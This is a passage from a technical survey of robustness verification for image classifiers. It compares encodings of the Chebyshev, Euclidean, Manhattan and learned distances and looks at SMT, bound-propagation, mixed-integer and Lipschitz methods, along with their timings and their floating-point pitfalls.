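The point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the nearby pixels. In the version that Mohapatra and colleagues use, a pixel's weight is 1 minus its distance from the point, or 0 if it is more than one pixel away. The software then divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights.

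For a fixed image, the brightness of each new pixel depends only on θ, but in a complicated way. A corner of an MNIST image is 19 pixels from the centre, so the corresponding point moves one pixel for every 3 degrees of rotation. In a quarter turn it moves 30 pixels, and the brightness can rise and fall many times. Linear arithmetic cannot express the sines, square roots and divisions. Nonlinear real arithmetic could, by replacing cos θ and sin θ with two variables whose squares add up to 1, but such formulas for hundreds of pixels would probably overwhelm a general solver.

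Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear bounds shows in one pass that a set of images is correctly classified, the proof also covers every mixture of those images. Mixing an upright 1 with one lying on its side gives a cross, which a good classifier need not classify as a 1. The user therefore has to divide the range of rotation angles and verify each piece separately, and they found that good results required about 40,000 pieces.

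They reduced the work by computing the ranges of the network's units separately for each small piece, merging these ranges, and deriving the linear bounds only once from the merged ranges. Without splitting, they proved an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units robust up to 0.6 degrees on average. With intervals of half a degree, each divided into 100 pieces, the average rose to 46.2 degrees, close to the 51.4 degrees at which a grid search found misclassified images. The gap was wider for a CIFAR-10 network, with robustness proved up to 14.8 degrees and misclassified images found at 37.5 degrees.

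The grid search alone proves nothing about the angles between its points. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also starts from sampled values, but turns them into piecewise linear limits on each pixel that hold for every value in the range. It does this with Lipschitz optimisation, which bounds a function's values between the samples using a limit on how fast the function can change. The method covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

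Limits of this kind would suit an SMT solver. Each pixel xᵢ gets a lower and an upper limit that depend on θ, so all pixels share one angle but each can vary slightly on its own. This is an outer approximation, so a counterexample may be spurious. To check, the user rotates the original image by the angle that the solver returned and runs the classifier on the result.

Some changes have only finitely many settings, so they can be checked by trying every setting, without a solver. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for every shift by whole pixels and every position and size of a square patch covering part of the image, which took less than 1.4 seconds on average for each of their networks. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) makes the same point about blurs in which only the kernel size varies. An MNIST image allows 27 kernel sizes, from 2 by 2 to 28 by 28, so running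 the classifier 27 times gives an exact answer.

### Searching a generator's inputs

Nobody has a formula for changes such as a different handwriting style or a face growing older. A generator network can learn them from examples. It takes a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and produces an image, and nearby vectors usually give similar images. If G is the generator and u₀ the vector for the original image, the query becomes:

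*Is there a u in a small box around u₀ such that the classifier gives G(u) a different class?*

The box represents a set of mostly realistic images, which no simple region of pixel space could describe. Brückner and Lomuscio cite work from 2021 and 2023 that verifies classifiers in latent space.

If the generator uses only ReLUs, its layers can be placed in front of the classifier and encoded exactly. The solver then has fewer inputs but more ReLUs. Even a small generator with 256 hidden units would add eight times as many ReLUs as Joosse's classifier has. Many generators also use sigmoids, which linear arithmetic can only approximate. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* trains a generator to learn changes from data and then verifies the classifier against them. It uses sigmoid refinement because of this approximation.

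The guarantee covers only inputs that the generator can produce. Suppose a generator for the toy network has learned that the two inputs always cancel out, so that G(u) = (u, −u). Their sum is then 0 for every u, and the solver proves the network robust over the whole latent space. If a real input is (0.6, 0.4), the network still produces a tie, but the proof doesn't cover that input.

The generated images may not include the original, because a generator rarely reproduces a given image exactly. Adding the constant difference c − G(u₀) to every generated image corrects this, so that u₀ gives c. A latent box around a 4 may also contain images of a 9, so a counterexample may be an image that the classifier labels correctly. The user therefore has to look at the image that the solver returns, whereas with a small pixel distance the user can usually assume that the class has not changed.

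### Distances that are themselves networks

A learned perceptual distance also relies on a second network, but uses it to compare images instead of producing them. The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the values of the hidden units. At each position in a layer, it scales each image's vector of values to length 1, then takes the squared differences and multiplies them by weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It then averages the results over positions and adds them up across layers.

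In a robustness query, the original image is fixed, so its hidden values are constants that the user can compute in advance. The hidden values of x are unknown, so the query must contain the whole distance network as well as the classifier, with x as the input to both. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can declare several networks in one query, which means the user need not merge the two. The squares and the scaling require nonlinear arithmetic. If the distance used absolute differences instead of squares, omitted the scaling, and had a network with only ReLUs, it would have an exact linear encoding, because the helper variables for the Manhattan distance work for hidden values as they do for pixels. But this distance would differ from LPIPS, and someone would have to check that it still agrees with people's judgements.

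The size of the network used to compute a perceptual distance is a serious obstacle. One version of LPIPS uses VGG16, the classifier from a VNN-COMP benchmark, which is much larger than the digit classifiers in most SMT experiments. Bound tightening would also have to start from nearly all possible images, as with a large Manhattan ball. Adding a pixel box would help, but it would exclude images that the perceptual distance allows.

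The distance network can have adversarial examples of its own. It discards information, as all recognition networks do, so two images that look different to a person may have almost the same hidden values. A solver can return any x that satisfies the formula, including an image that fools both networks.

### Measuring distance on movement

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, measure the Euclidean distance between the optical flows of two videos instead of between their pixels. Optical flow records how far and in which direction each part of the picture appears to move from one frame to the next. When they brightened a frame, its flow hardly changed, because the movement was the same.

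Their method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change, to replace the infinitely many possible flows with a finite grid. It then treats the search for the nearest adversarial example as a cooperative game in which one player picks a flow and the other decides how to alter it. It does not use an SMT solver. For a video of a hammer throw, a gradient-based search found an adversarial example at a distance of 5,670.31. A separate search showed, after 1,000 iterations, that there was none within 52.95. The true minimum lies somewhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of 107.

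The Lipschitz constant applies to changes in the video, but the grid consists of changes in the flow, so the lower figure also depends on how the two are related. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that this relation depends on how one computes the flow, but do not pursue it. An SMT encoding would have to state the relation explicitly by including the flow computation in the query. It would also need a separate limit on brightness, since a change that leaves the flow unaltered has zero size under this distance.

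### Layers after the classifier

Extra layers can also go at the end of a network, to express conditions on its output. In *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) use them for variants of robustness that account for the classifier's confidence. Under "relaxed" robustness, for example, a misclassified input counts as a violation only if the classifier is sufficiently confident in the wrong answer. The inputs still come from a Chebyshev box.

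Confidence is the softmax of the scores, which involves exponentials, so the encoding approximates it by the gap between the two highest scores. With a threshold of 80 per cent, a gap below ln 4, or about 1.39, guarantees that the confidence is below the threshold. A larger gap does not guarantee that the confidence is above it. With ten classes, the confidence could be as low as 31 per cent, so the user should calculate it for any counterexample.

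The conditions then become ReLUs. Several inequalities L₁ ≤ 0, …, Lₘ ≤ 0 all hold exactly when

ReLU(L₁) + … + ReLU(Lₘ) ≤ 0,

because no term can be negative. Mixing "and" with "or" takes more layers and a small tolerance, which Afzal and colleagues set to 0.0001. Proofs remain valid, and although a counterexample could in theory miss a condition by a tiny margin, they saw no such case.

They evaluated the method on 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The much smaller comparison with direct encodings covers only MNIST, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the other benchmarks. On MNIST, Marabou did better with the added layers than with the same conditions written directly as constraints, and αβ-CROWN, a verifier that can run on GPUs, did better still. αβ-CROWN has no interface for such complex conditions, so it could not have been included without the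 layers.

An earlier section suggested computing the Manhattan distance D as an extra output of the network. The same construction can merge the limit on D with the comparison of scores. Inside the box of radius r, an input is a counterexample for class k exactly when

ReLU(D − r) + ReLU(f_y(x) − f_k(x)) ≤ 0.

For the toy network at radius 0.6, the point (0.6, 0.4) has D = 1, so the first term is 0.4, which rules the point out. We can't tell from the experiments of Afzal and colleagues whether this would be fast, because their conditions involve only the scores, while D needs a ReLU for every pixel.

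## The case for methods other than SMT

An exact encoding has to describe the whole ball. Some other methods need only the largest value of a weighted sum inside the ball, or the distance from the ball's centre to a plane. Both quantities have short formulas for the Chebyshev, Euclidean and Manhattan distances, so robustness can still be easy to verify under a distance that is hard to encode.

### Dual norms

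Earlier sections gave a separate range for a weighted sum over each of these three balls. One rule covers them all. Write w·(x − c) for w₁(x₁ − c₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − cₙ). Over a ball of radius r around c, its largest value is r times the dual norm of w, a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the distance:

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Change that reaches the maximum | Largest x₁ + x₂ in the toy network at radius 0.6 |
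|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | sum of the absolute weights | every feature moves by r | 1.2 |
| Euclidean | square root of the sum of the squared weights | each feature moves in proportion to its weight | 0.849 |
| Manhattan | largest absolute weight | one feature uses the whole budget | 0.6 |

An input is in class B only if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so the Euclidean and Manhattan values are enough to prove robustness without a solver or helper variables.

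Bound propagation extends this to deeper networks. Working back from the scores to the input, it combines its linear bounds on the ReLUs into a linear function of x that is never larger than the gap f_y(x) − f_k(x) between two scores. The dual norm gives the function's minimum over the ball. If the minimum is positive for every other class k, the network is robust. Otherwise the user has a lower limit on the gap but neither a proof nor a counterexample, so bound propagation alone is incomplete. (For the Hamming ball, the sum of the t largest possible decreases replaces the dual norm.)

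### Where the shape of the ball gets lost

The dual norm is exact, but the linear bounds on the ReLUs are not. These bounds depend on the range of each ReLU's input, and the separate ranges together form a box.

Suppose class B in the toy network scored ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The smallest Euclidean distance to a tie would still be about 0.707. In a Euclidean ball of radius r, each input ranges from −r to r, and the usual upper bound on ReLU(xᵢ) is (xᵢ + r)/2. Class B therefore scores at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + r, which is at most about 1.707r by the dual norm. At radius 0.6 this is 1.024, so the proof fails. The constant r is too large because the two ReLU bounds are both exact only when both inputs are at the ends of their ranges, which the ball does not allow.

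*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce this constant. In the example, a short calculation is enough. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the score of class B is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. In the ball, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most r√2, so the constant falls from r to r/√2, and the limit at radius 0.6 falls to 0.849, the true maximum. With n such terms, the constant shrinks by a factor of √n.

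SDP-CROWN derives the general bound from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can represent how a network's units vary together but is too slow for large networks. The bound adds only one parameter per layer and also extends to ellipsoids, which include Mahalanobis balls. The same calculation for a Manhattan ball, where |x₁| + |x₂| is at most r, would reduce the constant by a factor of n, but SDP-CROWN does not cover this case.

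### α,β-CROWN on Euclidean balls

α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, it splits a ReLU into its two cases, or splits the input region, and bounds each part separately. In 2025 its developers added a step that removes parts of the region where no counterexample can exist, as Kaulen and colleagues report. For small networks it can also use mixed-integer programming. Its main algorithms for ReLU networks are complete in theory, but in practice the tool may reach its time limit and return "unknown".

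Users of alpha-beta-CROWN mostly work with boxes. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), which applies the tool to AI-controlled systems, describes its input domain as a hyper-rectangle. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, says the simplest way to split the input region is to cut its longest edge, which makes sense only for a box. But the tool's bounds also work for Euclidean and Manhattan balls, because the last step in computing them uses the dual norm, and splitting ReLUs does not require a box.

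The results on Euclidean balls are good for small networks and small radii. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, tested α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, using 1,000 correctly classified images and a limit of 300 seconds. On an adversarially trained network at radius 1, an attack failed to find a counterexample for 774 images, and α,β-CROWN proved 672 of them robust. At radius 1.5, the attack failed for 471 images, and α,β-CROWN proved 248 of them robust. Their own semidefinite method proved 762 at radius 1 and 411 at radius 1.5. They ran everything on an Apple laptop, presumably without the kind of GPU that α,β-CROWN is designed for, so α,β-CROWN might do better on other hardware.

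Larger networks are much harder to verify. Chiu and colleagues measured the percentage of 200 test images that each method could prove to be correctly classified and robust. In the table, α-CROWN is bound propagation with optimised ReLU bounds, and β-CROWN adds ReLU splits. The Lipschitz method appears further below.

| Network | Euclidean radius | Upper limit from attacks | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN |
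|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 36% | 29% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% | 16% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz column. On the CIFAR-10 network, which has about 65,000 units, β-CROWN took 289 seconds per image and SDP-CROWN took 73. On the fully connected network, β-CROWN proved more than SDP-CROWN but took 302 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for SDP-CROWN. Splitting can therefore make up for loose bounds when the network is small and the user can wait.

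There seems to be no published test of α,β-CROWN on Manhattan balls. The tool can compute a valid bound for them, but the calculation above suggests that treating each ReLU's range separately could loosen that bound even more than it does for Euclidean balls.

### Projecting onto planes

The dual norm also gives the distance from a point c to the plane w·x = t, which is |t − w·c| divided by the dual norm of w. For the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 in the toy network, this gives 0.5, 0.707 and 1, the three least distances from the first section.

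*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* builds a verifier, FGP, on this formula. Like GeoCert, FGP explores the polyhedra on which the network is linear, but it replaces GeoCert's quadratic programmes with the distance to the infinite plane that contains each face. That distance is never larger than the distance to the face, so FGP may visit polyhedra outside the ball but cannot miss one that reaches into it. The search goes as follows:

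1. FGP starts in the polyhedron that contains c.
2. It computes the distance to each plane where two classes tie. If one of these planes is within r, FGP finds the point p on it that is nearest to c. If the network ties or changes class at p, FGP returns p as a counterexample. Otherwise it returns "unknown".
3. It computes the distance to each plane where a ReLU switches between active and inactive. If the plane is within r, FGP adds the polyhedron on the other side to a queue.
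4. It repeats these steps for each polyhedron in the queue. If the queue runs out, the network is robust.

Both definite answers are reliable, but the method is incomplete because it can also return "unknown". In the earlier network, class A always scores 0.3 and class B scores the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The nearest tie is at (0.3, 0.3), a Euclidean distance of 0.424, so the network is robust at radius 0.4. In the polyhedron where x₁ ≥ x₂, class B scores x₂, and the tie plane is the line x₂ = 0.3. The nearest point on that line, (0, 0.3), lies outside the polyhedron. Class B scores 0 there and the network still chooses A, so FGP returns "unknown". A user could pass such cases to a constraint solver.

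The experiments used 100 images per network, a Euclidean radius of 0.25 and a time limit of 120 seconds. The table shows how many images each tool proved either robust or not robust. The last column gives the results for the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

| Network | FGP | Median time | GeoCert | Median time | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 95 | 0.012 s | 91 | 11 s | 67 |
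| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 units | 88 | 0.17 s | 58 | 79 s | 0 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 units | 60 | 7.4 s | 20 | over 120 s | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 units | 93 | 0.057 s | 50 | over 120 s | 0 |

On the nine-layer network, 37 of FGP's undecided cases were timeouts and only three were "unknown". The last network is much larger but was easier, because its training had pushed the planes where ReLUs switch away from the training images, which leaves FGP few polyhedra to visit.

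A variant of FGP visits the polyhedra in order of distance, so it can return a radius within which it has proved robustness even if it runs out of time. After 60 seconds on a Fashion-MNIST network with three layers of 1,000 units, this radius averaged 0.083, compared with 0.021 for an early bound propagation method that took less than two seconds.

The Chebyshev distance is awkward for FGP because many points on a plane can be equally near under it, and FGP checks only one of them. At a Chebyshev radius of 0.01, FGP found no counterexample for any of the eight non-robust images on the two smallest MNIST networks, while ERAN, which combines bound propagation with mixed-integer programming, decided every case. The paper has no experiments with the Manhattan distance. Under that distance, the nearest point on a plane changes only one pixel. If this takes the pixel outside its valid range, FGP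 also returns "unknown".

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. Suppose the gap between the scores of classes y and k is g at the centre, and L is a Lipschitz constant for that gap. Then class k cannot overtake y within a distance of g/L. In the toy network, the gap is 1 at the centre and its constant for the Euclidean distance is √2, so the certified radius is 1/√2, which equals the true limit. Once L is known, certifying each input takes only one run of the network.

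Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for a deep network, listed as the "Lipschitz product" in the table above. This L is usually too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

Designers can avoid much of this loss by building a network from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. These layers are often orthogonal, meaning they preserve Euclidean lengths. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) replaces the last layer of such a network with a small one-hidden-layer network that has its own certificate. Because the earlier layers do not increase distances, a radius proved at the small network's input also holds at the input of the full network.

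One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 79.36 per cent of the test images correctly, and 67.13 per cent were both correct and provably robust at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their best figures were 51.84 and 39.27 per cent. Ordinary convolutional networks were already reaching about 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, so certifiability lowered accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points. Later designs may have narrowed this gap. The radius is also small. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 values of an image, moves each by only about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 255.

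The method is incomplete. If the radius it returns is smaller than the one the user wants, it provides no counterexample to examine. It is also of little use for verifying an existing network, since the constant of a network trained without this restriction is usually far too large.

### Searching a grid

The game-based search of Wu and colleagues uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between grid points. In the toy network with a grid spacing of 0.1, every input is within 0.071 of a grid point in Euclidean distance. Over that distance, the difference between the scores changes by at most 0.1. The difference is at least 0.1 at every grid point where class A wins, so any tie must lie within 0.071 of a grid point with a tie. The nearest such grid point is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707, so no tie can be closer than 0.636, which proves robustness at radius 0.6.

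Since the grid is usually too large to check completely, Wu and colleagues use a cooperative game like the one described earlier for videos. One player chooses a group of pixels, and the other changes a pixel in that group by one grid step. One algorithm samples promising sequences of moves, and the adversarial examples it finds give upper bounds on the smallest adversarial distance. A second algorithm works outwards from the original image and gives lower bounds.

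The user always gets an interval, but it can be too wide to be useful. For one MNIST image, the limits after a few iterations were 0.012 and 2.84, which left every radius between them undecided. The limits converge in theory, but only to within the precision of the grid, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. With 784 pixels and a spacing of 0.1, the grid has 11⁷⁸⁴ points, and an input can still be as far as 1.4 from the nearest one.

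Wu and colleagues say that their results hold for any distance metric. The proofs need only the general properties of a metric and a Lipschitz constant for it, but someone has to find that constant for each new metric, and a loose one requires a finer grid. The proofs don't cover the Hamming distance, because moving from a grid point to the middle of a cell changes all 784 pixels, so the distance is 784 however fine the grid is.

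### What an SMT solver still offers

All these methods rely on the region having a simple shape, and extra conditions on the input can make the shape more complicated. Suppose a retired applicant's income is not allowed to rise. An SMT user can add this condition to the formula in one line. A user of bound propagation can either divide the region into cases or ignore the condition. Ignoring it keeps any proof valid but may prevent the method from finding one.

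VNN-COMP allows some logic of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe its queries as alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and", for both inputs and outputs. However, writing 20 independent either-or conditions in this form can produce more than a million alternatives. An SMT solver can keep the conditions separate and rule out many combinations at once.

An SMT query can also contain several networks, such as Joosse's classifier and detector. Other tools are starting to support this now that VNN-LIB allows it too. Marabou was not among the tools in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark, so an SMT solver is not necessarily the best choice for standard queries, even if it can express more.

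Marabou's checkable proofs, where available, are another advantage. The β-CROWN algorithm ignores rounding errors, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). In a test on networks with planted backdoors, it wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97 per cent.

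## Whether exact encodings are worth their cost

An exact encoding can take a solver hours where a simpler region takes seconds. The argument for spending the extra time is that only a complete verifier can distinguish a network that is not robust from one whose robustness is merely unproven. But a user who accepts a box and some undecided queries could use the same hours to check a larger network or a wider radius.

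### What undecided queries hide

Experiments with the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify provide evidence both for and against exact encodings. *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017) introduced the method, and the final version, written with Xiao, tested it on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, using the Chebyshev distance. At least 14.36 per cent of the test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the radius tested. The solver ran out of time on another 16.45 per cent, so the true figure could be as high as 30.81 per cent.

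They then set the smallest weights to zero, 80 per cent of them in the first layer and 25 per cent in the second, and ran the verifier again. The lower limit rose slightly, to 15.03 per cent, and the upper limit fell to 18.26 per cent, mainly because the solver finished more queries (the mean time dropped from 127.9 to 30.2 seconds). Counting only proofs would make the sparser network look much more robust than the original, because the count depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is. An incomplete verifier has the same problem on a larger scale.

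Attacks cannot reliably settle the undecided cases. Tjeng and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack succeeds less often as the nearest adversarial example approaches the edge of the permitted region. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose nearest adversarial examples lie just inside that edge.

### Where the time goes

Encoding a distance exactly can slow a solver by adding case splits, enlarging the linear problem, and weakening bound tightening. The table shows what each encoding adds for an MNIST image. Its last column gives the region that bound tightening starts from if it handles each pixel separately.

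| Distance and encoding | Added variables | Added constraints | Added case splits | Starting region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, two bounds per pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | the ball itself |
| Manhattan, helper variables | 784 | 1,569 | 0 | Chebyshev box |
| Manhattan, increases and decreases | 784 | 1 | 0 | Chebyshev box |
| Manhattan, one ReLU per pixel | 1,568 | 785 | up to 784 | Chebyshev box |
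| Euclidean, squared distance | 0 | 1, quadratic | 0 | Chebyshev box |
| Hamming, 0–1 variables | 784 | 1,569 | up to 784 | every valid image |

Case splits may be the worst of these problems because each one can multiply the number of cases the solver must check. The Manhattan distance can be encoded without them, so the slow searches of Carlini and colleagues, who used one ReLU per pixel, reflect that encoding more than the distance itself.

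The size of the linear problem also depends on the encoding. Simplex turns every inequality into an equation with one extra variable. Joosse's classifier has 42 equations, and encoding Manhattan distance with helper variables brings the total to 1,611. Writing each change as an increase minus a decrease describes the same ball with a total of 43. The running times probably differ by less than the equation counts do, since most of the 1,611 equations involve only a few variables and solvers skip zero coefficients.

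Both versions need one constraint that connects all the pixels. In a box, simplex can move a pixel within its bounds without reducing how much the others may change. With a shared limit, a larger change to one pixel may force simplex to reduce the change to another, which alters the input of every unit in the first hidden layer.

Weaker bounds are harder to avoid. Manhattan and Chebyshev balls of the same radius have the same bounding box, so interval bounds computed from that box cannot distinguish them. For the toy network at radius 0.6, interval bounds gave an upper bound of 1.2, while a linear programme that includes the Manhattan distance constraint gives the true maximum of 0.6.

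Loose ranges also weaken the relaxation that a mixed-integer solver uses before it splits. If a ReLU's input z lies between −u and u, the relaxation allows outputs up to (z + u)/2. At Manhattan radius 0.7, interval bounds give u = 1.4. The distance constraint still limits z to 0.7, but the relaxed score of class B can reach 1.05, so the solver has to split. With the correct range, u = 0.7, the relaxed score is at most 0.7 and the proof needs no split.

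Tjeng and colleagues describe three ways to compute these ranges. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation, but it gives the best possible range only if the values feeding into a unit can vary independently, as pixels can in a box but not when they share a budget. Linear programming accounts for the budget but approximates the ReLUs. Solving the full mixed-integer problem is exact and can be very slow, although the user can stop it early and still have a valid range. With 32 hidden units, either of the last two methods requires solving 64 problems, a maximum and a minimum for each unit, before the main search begins. For the first layer, the dual-norm formulas give the same ranges with almost no computation if no pixel reaches the end of its valid range.

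### Mixed-integer times

Tjeng and Tedrake tested two MNIST networks, one with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units and one with three layers of 24. The second matched the network of Carlini and colleagues in size and reported accuracy. For each of ten images, the solver searched for the nearest adversarial example in Manhattan distance for each of the nine wrong classes. A separate experiment on 500 images allowed only blurred versions of the original, made with any 5 by 5 kernel of non-negative weights that summed to 1. The blur results below cover only cases where some blur produced the wrong class.

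| Network | Permitted change | Median time | Longest time | Median least Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 units | any | 17.2 s | 3,639 s | 6.37 |
| 40 and 20 units | blur | 1.8 s | 14 s | 64.9 |
| 3 layers of 24 units | any | 1,116 s | 39,294 s | 7.52 |
| 3 layers of 24 units | blur | 7.2 s | 533 s | 67.6 |

The nearest blurred adversarial examples were about nine or ten times as far away, yet the solver found them much faster because a blur has only 24 free parameters and keeps each pixel between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. Tjeng and Tedrake think the tighter pixel ranges matter more than the small number of parameters, which fits the account of bound tightening above.

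All 90 unrestricted searches finished on each network. The mean least distance was 7.74 on the three-layer network and 1.73 for the few searches that Carlini and colleagues finished on their plain network, so those few were probably among the easiest.

For the other distances, Tjeng and Tedrake report only that performance was "comparable". The final version of the paper charts the times for all three distances but does not give the figures in the text. The Chebyshev encoding adds one variable that bounds every change, and the Euclidean encoding adds none but needs a solver that can minimise a quadratic function. Neither adds case splits. The similar times are weaker evidence than they seem, because a search for the nearest adversarial example has no radius in advance, so each pixel could take any value from 0 to 1 under all three distances. The Chebyshev distance therefore lost its main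 advantage, the tight bounds on each pixel that it would have in a query with a small fixed radius.

The comparison with SMT solving also needs care. Katz told Tjeng and Tedrake that the SMT-based method took a median of two to three days, 155 to 230 times as long as the median for their own method on the three-layer network. They attribute the speedup to finding the minimum in one run instead of a series of queries, and to the objective, which guides the search. But a user who only wants a yes or no at one radius would not need a series of queries. Tjeng and Tedrake also do not say which distance or hardware Katz's figure refers to.

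Supporters of faster methods can point to the slowest runs. In each of the ten slowest searches on the three-layer network, the solver had found an adversarial example within 10 per cent of the least distance after 300 seconds, although the longest run took almost 11 hours. The solver spent most of that time making small improvements and proving that no example was closer. But nobody could have known after 300 seconds that the example was so close to the optimum, because the least distance was still unknown.

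Later work has improved the encoding of the network more than the encoding of the distance. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* compares the ReLU encoding used by Tjeng and Tedrake with tighter ones, which divide each unit's inputs into groups. The tighter encodings solved more Manhattan-distance minimisation problems in less time. For the Euclidean distance, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues decided none of the six-layer cases in the previous section's FGP experiments. No recent published test seems to time all three distances on the same fixed-radius queries.

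### A fair comparison of distances

Such a test would not be fair if it used the same radius for every distance. In the toy network, a radius of 0.6 is 120 per cent of the least Chebyshev distance to a tie, 85 per cent of the least Euclidean distance and 60 per cent of the least Manhattan distance. The solver would therefore have to find a counterexample for the Chebyshev distance but prove that none exists for the other two. Matching the average change per pixel would not make the test fair either. According to the partition-based study, a Manhattan radius of 5, spread evenly over an MNIST image, corresponds to a Chebyshev radius of only about 0.006. But that Manhattan radius also allows five pixels to change from black to white, which the Chebyshev radius does not.

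A small increase in radius can sharply increase the number of ReLUs that might switch between active and inactive. Tjeng and colleagues found this increase when the radius passed 0.102 in a convolutional network trained to be robust at a Chebyshev radius of 0.1. Comparing two distances on this network, with a radius of 0.1 for one and an arbitrary radius for the other, would mostly measure which side of such a threshold each radius fell on.

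A better test would set each radius as a percentage of the smallest adversarial distance for that image, for example 50, 90 and 110 per cent. Where the smallest distance is unknown, the best attack can provide an estimate. The test should use the same networks, images, hardware and time limit for every distance measure, and count proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately. At least some of the networks should have had no robustness training, since training against one distance measure probably makes robustness under that measure easier to verify. The test should also use the best encoding for each measure, so it should not encode the Manhattan distance with a ReLU per pixel.

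König warns that mixed-integer solvers are highly sensitive to their settings, and substantially improved a verifier by tuning those settings automatically and running several configurations in parallel. Settings tuned on box queries could put every other distance at a disadvantage.

Until someone runs such a test, exact encodings look most useful as a last step. A box query or a bound based on dual norms can settle the easy cases, leaving the exact query for inputs where the difference between "not robust" and "not proved" matters. This is practical for networks with tens of hidden units, and sometimes for larger ones trained to be robust. König also trained a model to predict which queries will time out, so the verifier can abandon them early. That would save most of the wasted time but leave those queries undecided.

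### Real numbers and rounded ones

An exact encoding describes the network over real numbers, but computers round. Solvers such as Gurobi calculate with about 16 significant digits, and networks usually run with about seven. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference is enough to produce adversarial examples that MIPVerify had ruled out. Their method has three steps:

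1. Darken an image until the verifier's answer is about to change, so that it reports "robust" at one brightness and "not robust" at a brightness less than a ten-millionth lower.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the Chebyshev box where the correct class wins by the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of this input, staying inside the box, and keep those that reduce the margin until the network gives a wrong answer.

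They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five programs for computing the same convolutional layers. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. In 18 cases the input from the second step was already misclassified, so they did not need the random changes. The fastest of the five programs, which also rounds most heavily, had 32 of the successes.

These images were chosen to be as close to the limit as possible, so the results do not measure how often a proof about an ordinary image is wrong. They still weaken the case for exactness, because a complete verifier is most useful on queries close to the limit. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. This margin can fail, since Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave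 a false proof.

Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, is certain to be enough. A network's last layers can multiply its scores by ten million, so that a tiny rounding error gives the wrong class a clearly higher score. They see more promise in directed rounding, where the verifier rounds every bound outwards, but this has to match the program that runs the network. Using exact fractions would remove the solver's rounding errors but would probably be slow, and the result would still apply to a network that no standard software runs.

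Quantised networks avoid the mismatch if the solver models their integer arithmetic exactly. The solver also has to model the precision at which the network runs. Henzinger and colleagues cite a network that meets or violates the same specification depending on that precision.

### Rounding the distance itself

The Chebyshev distance needs one subtraction per pixel and then a maximum, so errors do not accumulate. The other distances are more sensitive to error. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution if each constraint is off by no more than 0.000001. Under the Chebyshev distance, a pixel can therefore exceed its limit by that much. With the helper variables for the Manhattan distance, all 784 pixels can do so at once, so the total distance can exceed the radius by almost 0.0008. Carlini and colleagues stopped their binary searches at 0.001, so this error would not be negligible there.

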